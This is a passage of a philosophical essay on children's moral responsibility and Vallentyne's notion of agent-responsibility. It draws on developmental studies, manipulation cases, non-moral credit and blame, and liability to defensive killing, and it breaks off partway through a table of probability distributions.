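If Elsie had waited for the neighbour to go indoors, that would show little beyond her expecting a scolding, which a child can avoid for purely prudential reasons. It would be more revealing if she refused to open the hutch for a friend when no adult was around, and explained that the rabbit might get hurt.

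### What six-year-olds understand

Most children of Elsie's age probably could give that explanation. Dahl and Srinivasan report in *Moral Development* (2026) that children show a moral perspective on their own and other people's actions by their third birthday. They often protest when one puppet destroys another's property, show guilt when they misbehave, and say that hitting is wrong because it hurts. Three- and four-year-olds typically say that hitting would be wrong even if there were no rule against it and even if adults allowed it. This suggests that they aren't just repeating what they have been told.

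Older theories of moral development, including Jean Piaget's and Lawrence Kohlberg's, held that young children confuse morality with convention, but later researchers such as Elliot Turiel challenged that claim. The evidence about hitting makes it hard to believe that an ordinary six-year-old cannot recognize any moral considerations, though it does not show what children think about rabbits.

Some parts of moral judgment take longer to develop. Between the ages of four and eight, children come to judge people more by what they intended and less by what happened (Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues, 2013). At around the same age, they begin to consider whether a person had a choice. Neuroscience News' *Child's Play* describes two studies by Shalini Gautam and colleagues with 236 Australian children aged four to nine. In one, the children heard about characters who brought a friend a birthday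 snack. Some could choose between a snack the friend liked and one the friend disliked, while others had only one snack to bring. The children then rated how nice or mean each character was.

Four- and five-year-olds considered only whether the friend got a good snack. From the age of six, children also considered what the character could have brought instead. The result held in the second study, where the characters bought toys for a party and left the other toy in the shop, so that nobody could seem mean for keeping it. The children were mostly white and middle class and came from one city, so this change may not happen at six everywhere.

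These studies are about how children judge other people, not how they guide their own conduct. But they suggest that a young child might have some awareness of moral considerations, such as that harm is bad, and still have a poor understanding of blame. A four-year-old Elsie might see that losing the rabbit is terrible for the neighbour without seeing why it matters that she let it out on purpose when she could have left it alone.

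Cushman and colleagues ask whether children shift toward judging by intent because their moral concepts change or because more general abilities develop. These abilities include theory of mind (working out what other people think and want) and executive function (which includes planning and holding back impulses). If general abilities explain much of the shift, moral competence and autonomy depend partly on the same abilities, so a child would rarely have a great deal of one and none of the other.

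An ordinary six-year-old probably has the minimal capacity that Vallentyne mentions. But most adults would blame Elsie less than they would blame a thirty-year-old who let the rabbit out for fun. Either moral responsibility requires more than that minimal capacity, or people have other reasons for blaming children less.

### Missing concepts or poor control

Cuypers argues in *Moral Education, Moral Responsibility, and Deontic Morality* (2011) that moral responsibility requires more. He thinks children must at least acquire the concepts of right, wrong and obligatory, and come to use them when they evaluate things. For this, their parents must explicitly teach them deontic vocabulary. On his account, Elsie might know that the rabbit could get lost, and even that the neighbour would be angry, without being able to think that she has an obligation to leave the hutch shut.

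This explanation would make children an excellent illustration of Vallentyne's distinction, since a child can plan and predict before anybody has taught her what an obligation is. But three- and four-year-olds already call hitting wrong and will disagree with an adult who permits it. Cuypers could reply that a child may condemn hitting without having the general concept of an obligation, which she would need to see that she owes it to the neighbour to leave his rabbit alone. That reply is plausible for a three-year-old, but less so for a six-year-old who has spent years arguing about turns and promises.

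Another explanation is that children have moral capacities but are worse than adults at using them. Elsie may know that she should leave the latch alone, and may say so at breakfast if asked, but fail to act on it when the rabbit is in front of her. Philosophers who take this view can treat children's responsibility as a matter of degree, because people get better at using what they know over many years. They can also apply the view to peer pressure, by asking how much harder it is for Elsie to act on what she knows when two older boys dare her to open the hutch.

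Fagan, Sifferd and Hirstein make a related argument about criminal law in *Juvenile Self-Control and Legal Responsibility*. They hold that a legally responsible agent must be able to understand her actions and make them conform to the law. Both abilities depend on executive functions such as planning and inhibition, which remain significantly immature through late adolescence, so a fifteen-year-old can understand the law as well as her parents do and still be less able to obey it.

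The idea that children have poor control explains much of the leniency shown to them, but it does not separate agent-responsibility from moral responsibility very well. Autonomy, as Vallentyne uses the term, includes control over one's intentions. If Elsie could not resist lifting the latch, her choice was less autonomous, and she is less clearly agent-responsible for what followed. Poor control would leave her agent-responsible but not morally responsible only if it specifically limited her ability to act on moral reasons. She would have to be able to resist lifting the latch when it was raining, but not when her only reason to resist was the neighbour's feelings.

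### Who is entitled to blame her?

Both explanations assume that a child's responsibility depends on her capacities. Some philosophers doubt that this settles how to treat her, partly because parents and teachers can rarely measure those capacities before they respond to what she has done. Another reason is that the people around a child help to create her capacities by treating her as someone who can be responsible. A theory based only on her capacities leaves out these relationships.

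Brandenburg (2021), in *Consequentialism and the Responsibility of Children*, reports Larisa Svirsky's proposal that a child can be responsible *to* a parent before she is responsible to the moral community at large. Elsie's mother could then hold her responsible for the rabbit, but a stranger who heard the story could not. *Blaming Kids* (2022) similarly argues that children may rightly blame each other, and that the best way to allow for this is to let the level of competence needed for responsibility vary with the person who judges. If the neighbour's six-year-old son loved the rabbit, he may be entitled to blame Elsie even if his father is not.

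This seems to fit how children live, since they blame each other constantly and often fairly. But it is a problem for anyone who thinks of responsibility as an entry on a person's record. If the son is right to blame Elsie and the father would be wrong to, her moral responsibility cannot depend on facts about her alone. Agent-responsibility avoids this problem because father and son can agree that she chose to open the hutch, knew what might happen and caused the loss, even if they disagree about who may be angry with her.

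The legal philosopher Gideon Yaffe goes further in separating leniency from capacity. He argues that young offenders deserve leniency because they have little say about the criminal law. According to Morse (2020), in *Against the Received Wisdom*, almost everyone in law and legal scholarship holds instead that they deserve it because, on average, their capacities differ from those of adults. On Yaffe's argument, a brilliant and self-controlled fourteen-year-old should get the same leniency as any other. But his argument is about punishment by the state, and it does not obviously apply to Elsie, since her neighbour also had no say in the rule against letting out other people's rabbits.

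### Teaching instead of blaming

On Strawson's view, adults manage young children and do not really reason with them. Brandenburg thinks this misdescribes how adults treat children. Elsie's mother is reasoning with her when she sits her down and asks how the neighbour must feel. In taking what Brandenburg calls a "nurturing stance", the mother holds Elsie to a norm and expects her to take part in learning why it matters, but does not hold her responsible for the harm.

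Brandenburg develops this view against Victoria McGeer and Anneli Jefferson, who defend *agency-cultivation* accounts of responsibility. On these accounts, holding someone to a norm, whether child or adult, is justified because it improves her ability to recognise and respond to moral considerations. Anyone who can be improved in this way counts as responsible, so a child is responsible for the same things as an adult, but to a lesser degree.

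Brandenburg worries that such accounts may count very young children as responsible. McGeer and Jefferson require some moral agency to begin with, but toddlers already share and comfort others when no authority is present. A child may also follow a rule at first just to stay out of trouble, then come to accept it for moral reasons years later. If such delayed effects count, almost any child who can learn a rule might be responsible.

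Her main objection, though, concerns adults. Suppose that the neighbour's lodger had let the rabbit out because he believes that nobody should keep animals in cages. The neighbour doesn't know in advance how the lodger will answer a reproach. They may disagree about the norm, and they may lack the time or energy to settle the disagreement. The reproach can still be useful in three ways:

- **Cultivation.** The lodger admits that he was wrong and becomes more considerate.
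- **Avoidance.** The neighbour learns that he cannot trust the lodger with his animals and keeps him away from them, or asks him to leave.
- **Accommodation.** They go on disagreeing about cages but agree that the lodger will leave the next rabbit alone and that the neighbour will build it a larger run.

Only cultivation is normally suitable for Elsie. She can refuse to apologise, but she cannot defend a considered view about pets and accept how it would affect her relationship with the neighbour. Brandenburg allows that a teenager may be able to do this, but she thinks adults should usually still protect the teenager from the full consequences, because part of the value of childhood is being able to try out opinions without losing relationships over them.

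Brandenburg's account explains why a parent may sound as though she is blaming a child when she isn't. It also fits well with agent-responsibility, because there is little point in discussing the rabbit with Elsie unless she chose to open the hutch and had some idea of what would happen. If the wind had blown it open, she would have nothing to learn. But Brandenburg's argument is mainly about why and how adults should respond to children. It does not show that Elsie lacks the capacity to be morally responsible, and someone could accept everything Brandenburg recommends while thinking that Elsie is slightly to blame.

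### What adults believe about children

If adults blame children less because they believe children are less capable, their beliefs about capacity should predict their judgments of responsibility. Li, Hardecker and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Deriving beliefs about children's moral responsibility from capacity beliefs*. They had 361 adults in the UK and the US read short stories about people of different ages whose behaviour depended on one of five abilities: motor control, inhibitory control, theory of mind, planning or moral evaluation. They then compared what participants expected people to be capable of at each age with how responsible participants held them. The relation between the two varied with the age of the person in the story, and how much responsibility participants assigned depended mostly on age.

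*Control-based moral responsibility judgments are modulated by the age of the judged* reports three further online studies, with 481 adults from the same two countries and characters aged from 2 to 40. Participants judged how likely a character was to behave in a blameworthy way, and how responsible the character would be if the behaviour came from lacking a specific kind of control. The two judgments were strongly linked for adult characters but showed no link for young children. This suggests that people may see early childhood as a general phase of reduced responsibility, whatever they think a particular child can control.

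This is a problem for the idea that ordinary leniency simply follows beliefs about capacity. *How strongly do moral character inferences predict forecasts of the future?* summarises earlier research in which people did consider young children less able to foresee consequences, control themselves and tell right from wrong. The same research found that intention affected people's judgments of children less than their judgments of adults, so the fact that Elsie opened the hutch on purpose would probably count for less than it would in the lodger's case.

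We can interpret the importance of age in at least two ways. Adults may use it as a rough substitute for capacities they cannot observe, as laws that set a minimum driving age do. Or they may think that young children are owed leniency simply for being children, as Yaffe's argument and Brandenburg's remarks on the value of childhood would lead us to expect. The results are consistent with both interpretations, and they do not show that the participants were right, since a widely shared habit of excusing children could be too generous or too crude. The stories in the later studies also attributed the behaviour to a lack of control, whereas Elsie had enough control to leave the latch alone.

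### The first action for which a child is responsible

A newborn is responsible for nothing, and most people think ordinary adults are responsible for a good deal. If so, there must be a first action for which each person is morally responsible, or at least a period in which such actions begin. In *Moral Responsibility: Agents' Histories and Little Agents*, Mele (2025) imagines this moment for a little boy, Mickey, who does something kind for a playmate. Mickey has known for quite a while that his choices have effects. Very recently, he has also come to see himself as an appropriate target of reactive attitudes such as gratitude and resentment. Mele says many readers may now give him some moral responsibility for the kindness. Mele also says there may be a grey area between actions for which a child has no moral responsibility and those for which she has some, but he sets it aside for simplicity.

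Mickey's two beliefs about himself come from Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that people must see themselves in both ways, on the basis of suitable evidence, to take responsibility for how they act. The time between the two beliefs is relevant to Vallentyne's distinction, although Mele does not discuss it in those terms. During that time, Mickey could choose actions for the effects he expected, but he didn't yet think anybody could properly thank or resent him for them. If Elsie is at that stage, she may be agent-responsible for the lost rabbit but, on Fischer and Ravizza's view, not morally responsible for it.

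Mele asks whether it matters how a child came to have her values. He imagines a second boy, Mike, a little rascal who would otherwise have been unkind to his playmate. While Mike sleeps, manipulators replace his values with ones like Mickey's, and the next day he performs the same act of kindness as Mickey. Mele is strongly disinclined to hold Mike morally responsible for it, because the values behind the act came from the manipulators and Mike would have had no chance of doing it without their intervention.

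Michael McKenna disagrees about such cases. He argues that every child's first values are a matter of "dumb luck", since no child chooses them. How a child acquired those values therefore makes no difference to whether the child is "a teeny bit free and responsible" when first acting on them. He thinks the content of the values can matter, because some may be so objectionable that they impair a child's moral agency.

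Mele replies by reversing the example. Suppose that the manipulators give nice little Mickey the rascal's values overnight, and he gleefully does something nasty in the morning. It seems unfair to blame him. Mele explains that Mickey had already learned from the consequences of his actions and changed his behaviour accordingly, which gave him a modest influence over his own values. This was less control than moral responsibility requires, but the manipulators wiped out its results. The new values were also very unlike his old ones, and he would have had little chance of being nasty without them.

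I find the reversed case persuasive, but much of its force may come from how drastic the change is. Ordinary children also acquire values without being asked, and few would say that a child isn't responsible for sharing her sweets just because her parents taught her to share. Mele does not rely on these cases to refute his opponents. He thinks his best examples involve adults who spent years shaping their characters before somebody reversed them.

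Vallentyne leaves open whether implanted values prevent a choice from being autonomous. If they do, Mike is not agent-responsible for his kindness either, so manipulation would not give us a clear case of a child who is agent-responsible but not morally responsible.

Mele does not offer a theory of how children become morally responsible, but he points out that any such theory must allow for a first responsible action. If a person could be responsible for an action only when she was already responsible for part of the state of mind that produced it, no child could ever become responsible. He suggests a weaker principle, on which someone with no responsibility at all for her state of mind lacks *full-blown* responsibility for the action. That would allow a child's first responsible actions to carry only a little responsibility.

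### Isn't Elsie at least a little to blame?

To be agent-responsible for the loss, Elsie had to understand that the rabbit might not come back. She presumably also knows what it is like to lose something she loves. A critic can therefore argue that she understood enough to see that she shouldn't open the hutch, and that she is a little to blame for opening it. If this holds in general, a child who is agent-responsible for harming someone is always morally responsible to some extent. A child could then be agent-responsible without being morally responsible, in Vallentyne's senses, only in cases like the sunburn, where no one else is affected.

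The general claim is too strong, because predicting that something will upset a person is different from seeing that as a reason not to do it. A boy may pull his sister's hair because he knows that she will scream. He might understand very well how people react and still treat their distress only as something to use or avoid. The three conditions don't rule out such a child. He would be agent-responsible for his sister's pain but lack the capacity that Vallentyne thinks moral responsibility requires.

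However, the objection is largely right about ordinary six-year-olds. Children give moral reasons against hitting at three or four, when Vallentyne thinks their choices are probably not yet autonomous. If both estimates are roughly correct, moral awareness usually comes before autonomy, and there might be no stage of normal childhood at which a person can choose autonomously but has no capacity for moral awareness. The order is uncertain, because Vallentyne offers no evidence for his remark about three-year-olds and both abilities surely develop gradually. But the evidence doesn't support the view that ordinary children become competent choosers before they become aware of morality.

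In *Children and Moral Agency*, Traina (2009) accepts roughly the reverse, that a child can be a moral agent without being autonomous. She argues that children and adults should nearly always count as moral agents, and that moral agency does not imply legal liability or the ability to state one's reasons either. On her view, a toddler who comforts a crying friend can be a moral agent even if she couldn't explain why she did it. In Vallentyne's terms, the toddler would not be morally responsible, because moral responsibility includes agent-responsibility, which requires an autonomous choice.

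The distinction may still be useful for particular harms that a child does not yet understand. Dahl and Srinivasan note that children apply their moral concerns in new ways as they acquire knowledge. Elsie may know that hitting hurts but believe that a rabbit is happier under a hedge than in a hutch. She foresees that it may never come back and thinks this would be good for it. She is agent-responsible for the loss, but she sees no harm to the rabbit, and she may be too young to see why the neighbour's wishes should count against its happiness. Vallentyne's brief remark about capacity does not settle whether she lacks moral responsibility for the loss or is a morally responsible agent with a good excuse.

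Talbert (2021) would challenge the distinction differently. In a reply to the philosopher Dana Nelkin, he argues that even if psychopaths lack the moral competence needed for cruelty, their actions can have a significance for other people that makes blame fitting. If he is right, Elsie's inability to grasp moral considerations would not be enough to rule out moral responsibility, since the neighbour might still properly resent what her conduct meant to him. This argument is less convincing for a child than for an adult psychopath. An adult who shrugs at the loss of a pet seems to show a settled contempt for its owner, while a six-year-old who wants to see a rabbit run may only have been thinking about the rabbit.

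Talbert also argues that Nelkin's reasoning commits her to a stricter view than she intends, on which a person is blameworthy only if she actually has moral understanding, not just the competence to acquire it. This view would excuse Elsie if she had never understood why it matters to leave other people's animals alone, even if she could easily have worked it out. It would also excuse many thoughtless adults, which is a reason to be wary of it.

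Suppose Elsie is an ordinary child who did understand but didn't stop to think. The neighbour tells her how much he loved the rabbit, and she listens, cries and says she will never do it again. If he was only teaching her, the conversation has achieved its purpose and he has nothing more to hold against her. If he also thinks she wronged him, he may still have something to forgive. I think most people would see a little forgiveness in what he does next, which is some evidence that they already think she is slightly to blame.

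## Is responsibility without moral content still responsibility?

If ordinary children become aware of morality before they can choose autonomously, few real people are agent-responsible without also being morally responsible. A critic may therefore doubt that Vallentyne's notion needs its own name, or that "responsibility" is the right one. Defenders of the notion can answer that people constantly give and take credit for things that have little to do with morality, and that disputes about who should pay for a harm often start from an agreed account of who did what.

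### The open goal

Honoré (1998), in *Being Responsible and Being a Victim of Circumstance*, defends a wide conception of responsibility, on which people are responsible for what they do, including aspects of it they never intended. Oedipus meant to kill a man in a quarrel, and since the man was his father, Oedipus is responsible for killing his father. Honoré holds that moral blame and criminal liability require something more, such as a capacity to decide rationally.

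Being responsible in this sense means taking credit or discredit for something that is one's own, and neither has to be moral. A party leader gets credit for winning an election even if the other side had run out of ideas. Fans blame a footballer for missing an open goal, and passengers blame a driver for overlooking a short cut. Honoré thinks we should welcome this practice because people who could not count their conduct as their own would have no achievements and little sense of who they are. His example is Václav Havel, who wrote to the public prosecutor during his first detention to ask for his release. Havel thought he had phrased the letter cleverly, but the authorities released him and then used the letter to discredit him. He blamed the circumstances for years, and accepted the mistake as his own only when he was in detention again.

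Honoré's conception is wider than Vallentyne's because it has no belief condition. The woman who sets off a bomb with her light switch flicks the switch on purpose, so Honoré would presumably count her as responsible for the explosion, whereas Vallentyne says that she only caused it. Honoré's conception also has some deontic content, which Vallentyne's lacks. If I trip you by sheer accident, Honoré says, I am not to blame, but I owe you an apology and must help you up. He holds that whenever a responsible person's conduct turns out badly for others, she has a moral obligation to try to put it right.

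Honoré therefore separates responsibility from blame, but not entirely from duty. But the duty to make amends does not always arise. A driver who misses a short cut while alone in the car has nobody to apologise to, and the mistake is still hers. Vallentyne can accept this part of Honoré's view and treat the apology as a matter of moral accountability.

### The spilled paint

Artists also receive credit that is not obviously moral. *Aesthetic Responsibility* (Wolf 2016) gives two examples. In the first, you walk into a friend's studio and see a canvas that looks like his best work yet. He tells you that he knocked some paint cans over it and has not cleaned it up yet. In the second, you admire a short story about a woman named Penelope and her pushy suitors as a sly comment on the *Odyssey*, until you learn that the author has never heard of the *Odyssey* and named her heroine after Penelope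 Cruz. The painter caused the pattern and the author wrote the story, but you withhold the credit you were about to give them.

Wolf rejects the suspicion that such credit is really moral praise for hard work and integrity. She gives Henry James credit for writing great novels, and does not much care whether he found it difficult or did it for the money. She also notes that people become fond of artists through their work. She loves Matisse but not Picasso, though she does not think Matisse is the better painter, and she can find nothing moral or immoral in the qualities that attract her. She counts this affection as a reactive attitude because Strawson's list includes a kind of love between adults, along with resentment and gratitude.

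Wolf's lecture on artists has a different emphasis from her earlier work. *Deep Responsibility and "Morality"* (Russell 2024) says that her 1990 book, *Freedom Within Reason*, was about a "deep" responsibility that makes people deserve praise or blame. The lecture describes a kind of responsibility that is deeper than causation but not essentially moral. A work belongs to an artist in this way if it shows something about the artist, which makes it a case of attributability.

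Wolf's examples are good evidence that non-moral responsibility exists, but they fit Vallentyne's version of it imperfectly. We do not expect Shakespeare to have been able to explain his choice of words, though Smith's account of answerability might lead us to, and whether he could have written different plays seems irrelevant. A songwriter may recognise the sadness in his song as his own even though he did not intend it, but if he neither foresaw it nor should have foreseen it, he is not agent-responsible for it. Agent-responsibility would fit a different painter, who sees that the spilled paint improves her picture. She deserves some credit for the finished canvas because she chose to leave the paint there.

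### Blaming Baggio

Roberto Baggio sent Italy's last penalty over the bar in the 1994 World Cup final, and when Italy lost, fans around the world blamed him. Matheson and Milam, in *The Case against Non-Moral Blame*, argue that blaming someone for a non-moral failure is never justified. They don't object to calling the kick terrible or being unhappy about it, but blame, as they understand it, also includes a demand that the person should have acted differently and is supposed to sting. They think blame is appropriate only if the person failed to meet an obligation, and they find no convincing argument that non-moral obligations exist.

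In one of Matheson and Milam's examples, a shoemaker called Dave sells you badly made shoes that give you blisters and ruin your holiday, so you ring the shop and shout at him. Now suppose that Dave gave you two pairs and let you return the one you liked less, and that the bad pair caused you no pain or trouble. Those shoes are just as shoddy, but it no longer seems right to be angry with him. Matheson and Milam conclude that you were angry about the pain, the lost holiday and the wasted money, which are all moral matters. Similarly, we may blame a NASA scientist whose careless error leaves the Earth exposed to an asteroid, but if a student makes the same error in a physics exam, we should only mark her down.

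Portmore, in *A Comprehensive Account of Blame*, takes non-moral blame more seriously and points out that we blame ourselves for bad taste, overeating and poor athletic performance. Matheson and Milam respond to the general argument from self-blame by asking what self-blame achieves that honest self-criticism could not. They concede that angry self-talk may help athletes, but say nobody has shown that calmer criticism would work less well.

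Agent-responsibility does not depend on how this dispute is resolved. Matheson and Milam accept that people can be responsible for actions with no moral significance, because a person can have control and knowledge even when nothing moral is at stake. Their alternative to blame even relies on such responsibility, since we can't grade someone's performance fairly without knowing how far she was responsible for it. For example, an examiner should mark a student down for a careless error, but not for a wrong answer that resulted from a misprint in the question.

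### Whom may we harm, and who should pay?

Vallentyne's notion is also useful to people who disagree about morality, because they can often agree about what someone chose, foresaw and caused. In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, McMahan (2005) describes a conscientious driver who keeps his car in good repair and always drives carefully. Through freak circumstances, he loses control and the car veers toward a pedestrian, who can save herself only by blowing it up with him inside. McMahan compares him with a man in an example of Judith Jarvis Thomson's. A villain pushes that man off a cliff where he is having a picnic, and he will crush a woman lying below with her leg in traction unless she impales him on her sun umbrella.

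Neither man is to blame, but the driver chose to drive knowing that there was a tiny risk of losing control, while the man on the cliff chose only to have a picnic. A person is *liable* to defensive killing, in McMahan's sense, if killing him would not wrong him. The table shows whom three theories count as liable, with an ordinary murderer for comparison. On the rights-based account, which Thomson defends, someone is liable if he will violate another person's right unless he is killed. On the culpability account, he must be to blame for the threat.

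| Who poses the threat | Knowingly took the risk | To blame | Rights-based account | Culpability account | McMahan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murderer with a loaded gun | yes | yes | liable | liable | liable |
| Conscientious driver | yes | no | liable | not liable | liable |
| Man pushed off the cliff | no | no | liable | not liable | not liable |

The three theories differ about the driver and the man on the cliff, but not about what either man did. McMahan also needs a difference between the two men other than blame, and the second column provides one. Otsuka (2013), in *The Moral Responsibility Account of Liability to Defensive Killing*, likewise distinguishes people who are blameless because they are not responsible for a threat from those who are blameless despite being responsible for it. McMahan (2018) also relies on this distinction when he gives up an earlier claim that it is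 normally wrong to kill either sort of innocent person in self-defence.

However, both philosophers call this *moral* responsibility, and McMahan describes the driver as a morally responsible agent. To test whether that matters, suppose a second driver is equally careful, but only because accidents are expensive. He cannot see other people's lives as a reason for anything. It would be strange if the pedestrian were permitted to kill the conscientious driver but had to spare this one, which suggests that agent-responsibility is enough for liability. There is still some support for McMahan's wording. Some philosophers argue that a charging tiger cannot violate anybody's rights because morality cannot constrain it, and they could say the same of the second driver. But unlike the tiger, he can understand the risk he imposes and decide whether the journey is worth it.

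Disputes about strict liability have a similar structure. Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, mentions landowners who may have to pay when a dangerous substance stored on their property leaks or explodes, even if nothing they did caused the accident. A theory that requires fault would make an owner pay only if she had been careless. Both sides can agree that she knew what was stored there and had good reason to think it safe. Honoré supports strict liability with the principle of taking the rough with the smooth, which says that people who control a situation and stand to benefit from it must also bear the losses. Nobody can derive this claim about fairness from a description of what the owner chose.

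When a child breaks a neighbour's window, the person who acted may not be the person who pays. Honoré says that the parents should pay even if the law does not require it. Adams agrees that this can be fair, without assuming that they brought the child up badly. He thinks that taking care of a child includes providing something like liability insurance for damage the child cannot put right. If the parents had no reason to expect trouble, they are not agent-responsible for the broken window. If they gave the child a catapult and left him alone facing the neighbour's greenhouse, they probably are. They may owe the neighbour the same amount in either case, but agent-responsibility would explain why the parents in the second case also deserve reproach.

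Adams considers responsibility a broadly moral concept, so he would not accept a neutral notion as an account of what it is. He regards no-fault responsibility as mainly a social and moral relation, not a causal one. In his main example, a builder called Ed contracts to finish a college dormitory by 15 August and misses the date because of an unlikely series of strikes, accidents and bad weather. Ed has to answer for the delay because he accepted the risk and the college was counting on him. This explains Ed's position well, but that position is what Vallentyne calls moral accountability. Ed is accountable for the delay much as Dora is for the window that Carl broke.

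### Is it only causation plus foresight?

Agent-responsibility differs from causing something that one expected to happen, although a sceptic could say that they are the same. Suppose that a man in a burning theatre, in extreme panic, shoves the woman in front of him, knowing that she will fall. His choice is probably not autonomous by Vallentyne's standard, so he is probably not agent-responsible for her fall. An agent can also be agent-responsible for an outcome that they did not foresee but should have.

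Even after adding autonomy to the definition, the sceptic can ask why the result should be called responsibility. It may seem too thin to support the serious judgments about people that Wolf had in mind in 1990, though Watson's defence of attributability against her also applies here. The disagreement is partly about a word, and Wolf now says it is relatively unimportant whether we call an artist's relation to her work "responsibility". Yet there is a good reason to use the word for what Vallentyne describes. People plead "It was an accident" or "I had no way of knowing" against a charge of wrongdoing, and the same facts also remove the credit for a brilliant chess move or a lucky investment.

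The objection is more successful in showing how much agent-responsibility depends on autonomy. A cat may learn that pushing a glass off the table brings her owner running, and push it for that reason. She causes the crash and in some sense expects it. If she is not agent-responsible for the broken glass, it must be because she cannot step back from what she wants and ask whether to pursue it. The objection therefore narrows agent-responsibility to agents with this capacity, though it does not defeat the notion. Vallentyne leaves open what else autonomy requires, so he has not said exactly which agents can be agent-responsible.

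### Standards that people can discuss

Williams (2017), in *Responsibility, Rationality and Judgment*, gives a different reason to doubt that responsibility could be free of norms. People hold one another responsible by asking for an account of what someone did and sometimes rejecting it. Other intelligent animals may return a favour or retaliate against an injury, but they cannot say what they object to or what they expect, so Williams concludes that they lack responsibility. Practices of responsibility usually presuppose standards that people can reason about, and calling someone responsible usually means judging her by those standards.

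Williams allows one exception. Sometimes we say that a person was responsible and mean only that she did it, and that the deed reflects her agency rather than some compulsion, derangement or bizarre coincidence. This is very close to Vallentyne's definition. But Williams adds that even this involves "a normative judgment of sorts", because we assume she has the capacities responsible agency requires.

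Williams uses "normative" for the demands of prudence and social roles as well as morality. The sunbather who cares nothing for morality can still discuss whether a tan is worth the pain. She can defend her decision or admit that it was stupid, so she has standards she can reason about, even though none is moral. The judgment that she has the necessary capacities is not moral either. To judge that someone can play chess, we have to know the rules, but we do not have to approve of her moves or think she ought to play. Likewise, to judge that someone can respond to reasons, we need some idea of what a reason is. Honoré offers a suitably modest standard when he describes a rational decision as one that connects a person's conduct with her general aims, whether or not it conforms to law or custom.

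We cannot remove that standard as well. If a woman saw no reason to take even the simplest steps toward anything she wanted, it would be hard to describe her as choosing at all. Williams's objection thus shows that agent-responsibility still depends on some norms, though not moral ones.

Williams also raises the more troublesome possibility that the abilities to reason and judge partly *consist* in taking part in practices of responsibility, a connection he says philosophers have yet to explore fully. If so, nobody could be an autonomous agent outside such practices. It is hard to imagine a community whose members criticise one another's investments but never complain of being cheated, so without moral norms there might be no agents at all. Even then, saying that the bather is agent-responsible for her sunburn would not apply a moral norm to her.

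### What should she have foreseen?

Vallentyne's belief condition covers what an agent "should reasonably have foreseen", and a critic can object that "should" and "reasonably" reintroduce moral content. Suppose a host serves a cake containing nuts, and a guest has an allergic reaction. If the guest told her about the allergy last week, we can say that she should have foreseen the reaction, in the sense that a person who reasoned well from what she knew would have expected it. This is a standard for beliefs, like the one the physics student failed to meet.

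But suppose the guest had said nothing and the host could easily have asked. Whether she *should* have asked depends on how dangerous such reactions are and how much trouble a host ought to take for her guests' safety, which is at least partly a moral question. Some philosophers believe in moral encroachment, the view that moral considerations also affect standards of belief, so that we need more evidence before we may believe that a cake is safe for others than that a pen will write. Matheson and Milam mention this view and deny that it applies everywhere.

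To keep his notion morally neutral, Vallentyne would have to limit "should have foreseen" to what the agent's evidence supported, and assume that moral encroachment is not universal. He could still hold the host responsible if she thought of asking and didn't bother, because she then knowingly took a risk. If she never thought of asking, and nothing she knew suggested it, she would not be agent-responsible for the reaction. Many people would say that she was negligent and owes the guest something. They could be right, but they would be applying a moral standard of care and describing her accountability. The objection thus narrows agent-responsibility to exclude some cases that we ordinarily call negligence.

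The word "reasonable" appears again in Vallentyne's account of the causal condition. As a rough approximation, he suggests measuring the impact of an agent's choice against a baseline of what would have happened if she had made a reasonable choice. Suppose that one woman can take $10 or $100, another can take $10 or $20, and both take $10. If the baseline is 90% of the best option, the first woman is responsible for a loss of $80 (measured from $90) and the second for a loss of $8 (measured from $18).

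If a "reasonable" choice meant a morally decent one, people with different moral views would calculate different losses. Vallentyne avoids this by basing the baseline on the agent's beliefs and her ability to choose, and he calls the approximation "very crude". His fuller account replaces it with the weighted average of her options. If both women were 90% likely to take the larger sum, the baselines would be $91 and $19, and the losses $81 and $9. These figures are almost the same as before, but they don't depend on what would have been reasonable. The calculation still requires assuming that money is good for the person who gets it, because a loss of value can only be measured against a standard of value. We can record that each woman chose the smaller sum and left with $10 without such a standard.

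### Resentment "in principle"

The last objection starts from Vallentyne's claim that reactive attitudes are appropriate in principle exactly when someone is agent-responsible. Strawson based resentment, one of these attitudes, on a moral demand for goodwill, so agent-responsibility may seem to be a moral notion.

But on the ledger conception, that claim is an assumption separate from the definition. The claim also requires only that *some* attitude be appropriate from *some* correct perspective. The bather may be annoyed with herself for falling asleep in the sun, which satisfies this requirement without any moral demand.

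The result is less comfortable in JoJo's case. If Wolf is right that JoJo cannot see what is wrong with torture and that we should not blame him for it, we might be left with little more than contempt for his stupidity as a ruler or reluctant admiration for his cunning. These attitudes seem to miss what matters most about him. Vallentyne can accept this, because he never claimed that agent-responsibility captures everything we want to say about a torturer. People may also fear JoJo and try to stop him without regarding him as a fit target for moral blame.

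Wolf's songwriter example raises a more serious difficulty for the link between reactive attitudes and agent-responsibility. A listener may love the songwriter for the sadness of a song that he never meant to be sad. If this love is an appropriate reactive attitude, then such attitudes can be appropriate toward someone who is not agent-responsible for the outcome. Vallentyne would have to deny that the love is a reactive attitude of the relevant kind, or give up the claim that the attitudes and agent-responsibility always go together.

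Giving up the claim would weaken the ledger conception only a little, because Vallentyne's three conditions do not mention attitudes. It would weaken the normative conception much more, because that conception defines agent-responsibility by the appropriateness of reactive attitudes. The normative conception would make the songwriter agent-responsible for the sadness, which he neither chose nor foresaw. The objection therefore leaves the notion of agent-responsibility intact, but it is a reason to prefer the ledger conception, which Vallentyne had treated as equivalent to the normative one.

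## How much of an outcome is an agent responsible for?

A person who drives a nail into a new tyre guarantees a flat, and so does a person who drives one into a tyre that was about to fail anyway. Vallentyne holds that both are responsible for the flat tyre, but that the person who ruined the new one is more responsible because her nail raised the chance of a flat more. The three conditions for agent-responsibility do not yield such comparisons alone, so he adds that an agent who knows what her choice may lead to is responsible for the change it makes to the probability of each outcome.

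These probabilities are objective chances, meaning tendencies of the world to go a certain way. They depend on the laws of nature and the state of the world at the time, not on what anyone believes. Vallentyne assumes that people's choices have such chances too, so someone might be 90% disposed to accept an invitation and 10% to decline it.

### Four sets of probabilities

The measure uses four probability distributions:

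- Pi, the initial chances just before the agent chooses. They reflect how likely she is to make each choice, how likely other people are to make theirs, and how likely it is that she will make no autonomous choice at all, perhaps because she has a seizure.
- Pa, the chances at the same moment on the assumption that she makes some autonomous choice.
- Pc, the chances at the same moment on the assumption that she makes the particular choice she does make.
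- Ps, the chances at a subsequent time, when we assess her responsibility. An outcome that has occurred by then has a chance of one.

Pc does not describe the moment just after the choice, because other things may happen while she is choosing, and she is not responsible for their effects. The differences between the distributions divide the final situation into four parts.

| Part | What it records | Classification |
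|---|---|---|
| Pi | the situation she starts from | brute luck |
| Pa − Pi | the effect of her choosing autonomously at all | brute luck |
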